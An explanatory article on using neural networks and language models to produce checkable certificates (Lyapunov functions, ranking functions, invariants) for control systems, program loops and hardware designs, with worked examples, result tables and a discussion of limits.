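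A counterexample rules out the candidate function, but the loop may still terminate. For the original loop, $\min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), 10)$ passes on all samples up to 10 but fails at 11, where its value stays at 10 instead of decreasing. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ proves that this loop terminates.

### Learning a controller and its certificate together

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The controller started as a standard linear one designed for small deviations from rest, while the Lyapunov network started with random weights. The trained controllers were nearly always linear too, so they were simpler than the Lyapunov network, which had two layers of tanh units and served as the certificate. The SMT solver dReal searched for counterexamples to the Lyapunov conditions.

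| System | State variables | Training | Search for counterexamples | Radius left unchecked around rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 s | 51 s | 0.1 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 s | 458 s | 0.1 |

The radii come from the formula Chang and colleagues used to leave out states close to rest, where both $V$ and its rate of change approach zero and cause numerical trouble for a solver. They call deviations of this size physically insignificant, but an angle of 0.2 radians is about 11 degrees. For the two-link robot, the solver checked a ball of radius 0.5, so the unchecked ball has a fifth of that radius. The proofs therefore show that the system gets close to rest, but not that it comes to rest.

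For the pendulum, the Lyapunov conditions held within a distance of 6 from rest. The certified region of attraction is smaller, because it must be a set of the form $V \le c$ that fits inside the checked area. It was still about three times as large as the region for the linear controller.

The evidence is weaker for the other two systems, the fan and the robot. Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly for both to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The later paper *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports errors and reproducibility problems with the method beyond two dimensions.

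### Certifying a larger region

Yang and colleagues reduced the computation needed to search for counterexamples by using a gradient-based attack during training and running α,β-CROWN only on the finished networks.

They also dropped an unnecessary requirement. Earlier methods made $V$ fall throughout a box of states, then certified the largest set $V \le c$ that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues require that every state in the box satisfy one of two conditions:

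$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \;\text{ and }\; f(x) \text{ is in the box}\,\big]$$

The certified region is the part of the box where $V < \rho$. The system can't leave it, because the next state is in the box and $V$ has not risen.

In one of the paper's examples, a state with two coordinates shrinks by 10% per step, $V$ is the squared distance from zero, and the box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The older method certifies the circle of radius 1, which covers 79% of the box, while the new one certifies the whole box. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, training could not meet the older requirement because the attack kept finding counterexamples.

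| System | State variables | Certificate | Controller's hidden neurons | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | network, 40 hidden neurons | 32 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | network, 40 hidden neurons | 32 | 39 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | quadratic function | 16 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | quadratic function | 24 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | quadratic function | 16 | 8.9 hours |

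In the last two rows, the controller doesn't receive the full state, so an additional network with 16 hidden neurons estimates it. The estimation errors also count as state variables, which doubles the total.

In the first two rows, the certificate is larger than the controller, with about 470 parameters compared to about 250, judging by the layer widths. For the harder systems, the certificates were quadratic functions, each built from a single matrix. Yang and colleagues note that these are often easier to train and interpret than neural certificates. A large certificate is therefore not always an advantage, although a network can describe regions that a quadratic function can't.

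Yang and colleagues also found an error in the code of an earlier method for a six-variable aircraft model. The method was meant to check every state whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, was between 0.1 and 1. The code instead applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate, which left only states where all six coordinates were at least 0.1 in absolute value. Those states fill $0.9^6$, or 53%, of the box, so the solver skipped nearly half of the states. With the error fixed, the method could no longer train a certificate for this system.

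*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to continuous time. Its certified regions were 5 to 150,000 times as large by volume as those from earlier methods, and its checks were 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal on the systems they could verify. Choosing the samples is part of the difficulty. In the cart-pole task, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so random sampling would nearly always miss it. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to find samples inside and outside the current region, and enlarge the box to follow simulated runs that return to rest.

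They also leave out the states nearest to rest, but the region they leave out, where $V < c_1$, is a better choice than a ball. They prove that $V$ falls wherever it is between $c_1$ and $c_2$, a condition that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) also uses in its tutorial example. A system that starts in this shell moves inwards until $V$ drops to $c_1$. It can't return, because $V$ would have to rise at the boundary.

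### Proving that loops terminate

Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, trained ranking functions for Java programs. One of their examples is the loop

"while x < y or x < z: x := x + 1"

No linear function of the three variables is a valid ranking function for it, but a network with two neurons is:

$$V(x,y,z) = \max(0,\,y-x) + \max(0,\,z-x)$$

Each time the loop body runs, at least one of the two differences is positive and falls by 1, while the other term falls or stays at zero. The certificate is longer than the loop body, which is a single addition.

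Giacobbe and colleagues' tool, νTerm, trained networks with seven neurons on 1,000 sampled runs per program and checked them with the SMT solver Z3. If the check failed, the tool did not retrain the network and gave no answer. The test set had 110 terminating programs from two established collections, and 14 that the researchers wrote to show the strengths and weaknesses of the tools they compared. Each tool had 60 seconds per program.

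| Tool | Established programs proved (of 110) | New programs proved (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| νTerm, average of five runs | 84.2 | 13 |
| AProVE | 98 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 95 | 1 |
| DynamiTe | 77 | 7 |

νTerm came third on the established programs. Its advantage was on loops whose conditions contain "or" or nonlinear terms such as $x^3 < y$, and the evidence for it comes mainly from programs chosen to have those features.

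Some loops give the network too little to learn from. The loop "while x > 0: x := -2x + 10" makes more than one pass only if $x$ starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4. In other cases, the network finds a function that works on every real run but fails the check. Suppose $i$ and $j$ start out equal, and the loop is

"while i < 100: i := i + 1; j := i"

The two variables are equal at the start of every pass, so training may produce $\max(0,\,100-j)$ as easily as $\max(0,\,100-i)$. But the solver also checks states that never occur, such as $i = 5$ and $j = 200$, where the first function rises from 0 to 94. The proof succeeds only if someone also supplies a loop invariant, in this case the fact that $i = j$ at the start of every pass.

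### Small certificates for hardware designs

*Neural Model Checking* applied neural ranking functions to digital circuits. A typical property is that a buffer keeps becoming full, however long the circuit runs. A separate automaton monitors the circuit and visits certain marked states infinitely often if the property fails. The network's value must fall on every step from a marked state and never rise on any other step. Because the circuit has finitely many states, the value can fall only finitely many times, so the property can't fail.

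Giacobbe and colleagues tested this method on 194 tasks from ten designs, with up to five hours per task. They used one network with 13 hidden neurons for each state of the automaton, whatever the size of the circuit. Before the check, they converted each network to integer arithmetic so that the solver checked the exact function that served as the certificate. The method completed 180 tasks, compared with 156 for a commercial tool, 117 for the academic tool nuXmv and 57 for ABC, also an academic tool. Only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample, because the random runs already covered most unusual cases.

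These certificates cannot exclude states that the circuit never reaches, which limits the properties they can prove. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) solves this with one network, $V$, that provides both an invariant and a ranking function. The method finds a threshold $\kappa$ such that $V \le \kappa$ in every starting state, and requires that $V$ never increase on a step from a state where $V \le \kappa$. $V$ therefore stays at or below $\kappa$ in every state the circuit reaches, so $V - \kappa$ works like a barrier function.

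The new method trains with a constraint solver instead of gradient descent. On tasks that combine safety with eventual progress, it was faster than the leading tools in 61% of cases and at least 100 times as fast in 43%. On pure safety tasks, it only matched the best existing tools, and 80% of those tasks took every tool less than a second.

### Language models that propose invariants

A language model can propose a loop invariant by reading the program, without a new network being trained. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) describes how an SMT solver then checks that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the desired property.

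*Lemur* (2023), an influential early system that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, illustrates the idea with a loop that repeatedly adds 4 to a 32-bit unsigned integer $x$. The property is that $x$ never equals 30. If $x$ starts at 0, the checks sort possible proposals as follows:

| Proposal | Holds at the start | Preserved by each pass | Rules out 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ is not 30 | yes | no, since 26 leads to 30 | yes |
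| $x$ is even | yes | yes | no |
| $x$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 | no | yes | yes |
| $x$ is divisible by 4 | yes | yes | yes |

The property itself is true but fails the second check, because the solver can't rule out 26. Only the last proposal completes the proof. It holds even when $x$ overflows and starts again from 0, because $2^{32}$ is divisible by 4.

*Loop Invariant Generation* reports success on every problem in the Code2Inv benchmark when using newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) found that models often need many samples to produce a correct invariant.

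A correct invariant can still be useless, as the second row of the table shows. *Quokka* (2025) therefore measures how much a proposed invariant speeds up the verifier. The form of an invariant also affects verification speed. In an example from *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), rewriting a long list of cases as a compact range made verification 3.47 times as fast.

Language models can also propose ranking functions. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, present RAINFALL, which asks a model to add a ranking function to a C program as ordinary code and assertions. One of their examples is the loop

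"while x > 0: x := x - y; y := y + 1"

From $x = 5$ and $y = -2$, the values of $x$ are 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. Because $x$ rises while $y$ is negative, $x$ is not a ranking function, and no other linear function is either. A two-phase certificate works. In the first phase, $-y$ falls by 1 per pass until $-y$ is negative. In the second phase, $y$ is at least 1, so $x$ falls by at least 1 per pass until the loop stops.

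RAINFALL accepts an answer only if it passes three checks. The first confirms that the model has not changed the original program, since the model could otherwise prove that an easier program terminates. The second confirms that the assertions include every condition a ranking function needs, and the third proves that the assertions hold. If a check fails, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again.

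With the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating programs. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of a 2026 software verification competition, proved 311, and AProVE proved 282. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346. The programs are public, so the language model may have seen some of them or their solutions in training. That could inflate the success rate, but it does not affect the validity of the proofs.

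This is the clearest case of a much larger model helping to certify a small program. Even PROTON's built-in model, which is small for a language model, has about a billion parameters, while the loop above has two assignments. The certificate is as short as the loop, and the solver doesn't have to analyse the language model.

### Inexact models, slow solvers and failed searches

Every certificate depends on the rule $f$ given to the solver. Yang and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are exact and that only the initial state is uncertain. Li, Hu and colleagues ignore integer overflow, so their termination proofs apply to unbounded integers, not to a real machine's 32-bit integers.

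A proven error bound, such as one from a neural abstraction, can close part of this gap. If the true next state is within $\varepsilon$ of the predicted one, and $V$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then the true drop in $V$ is at least the predicted drop minus $K\varepsilon$. With $K = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the predicted drop must exceed 0.02 to guarantee that $V$ decreases. That is impossible near the rest state, where $V$ is below 0.02, so the proof can show only that the system comes close to rest.

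Checking usually takes longer than training. In *Neural Model Checking*, training was faster than the solver on 97% of the tasks, and at least ten times as fast on 46%. Similarly, in the termination experiments, when Giacobbe and colleagues joined up to ten loop conditions with "or", training continued to scale well but the solver became the bottleneck. This limits how much a larger certificate can help, because a more expressive network is also harder to check.

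A failed search for a certificate does not show whether the system has the property. On one hardware design, a display controller, *Neural Model Checking* completed none of the ten tasks because training got stuck in local minima, while the commercial tool completed all ten. Li and colleagues note that every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, but termination is undecidable, so no method can find one in every case. Proving that a loop runs forever or that a controller is unsafe requires a separate search for an actual run that never ends or becomes unsafe.
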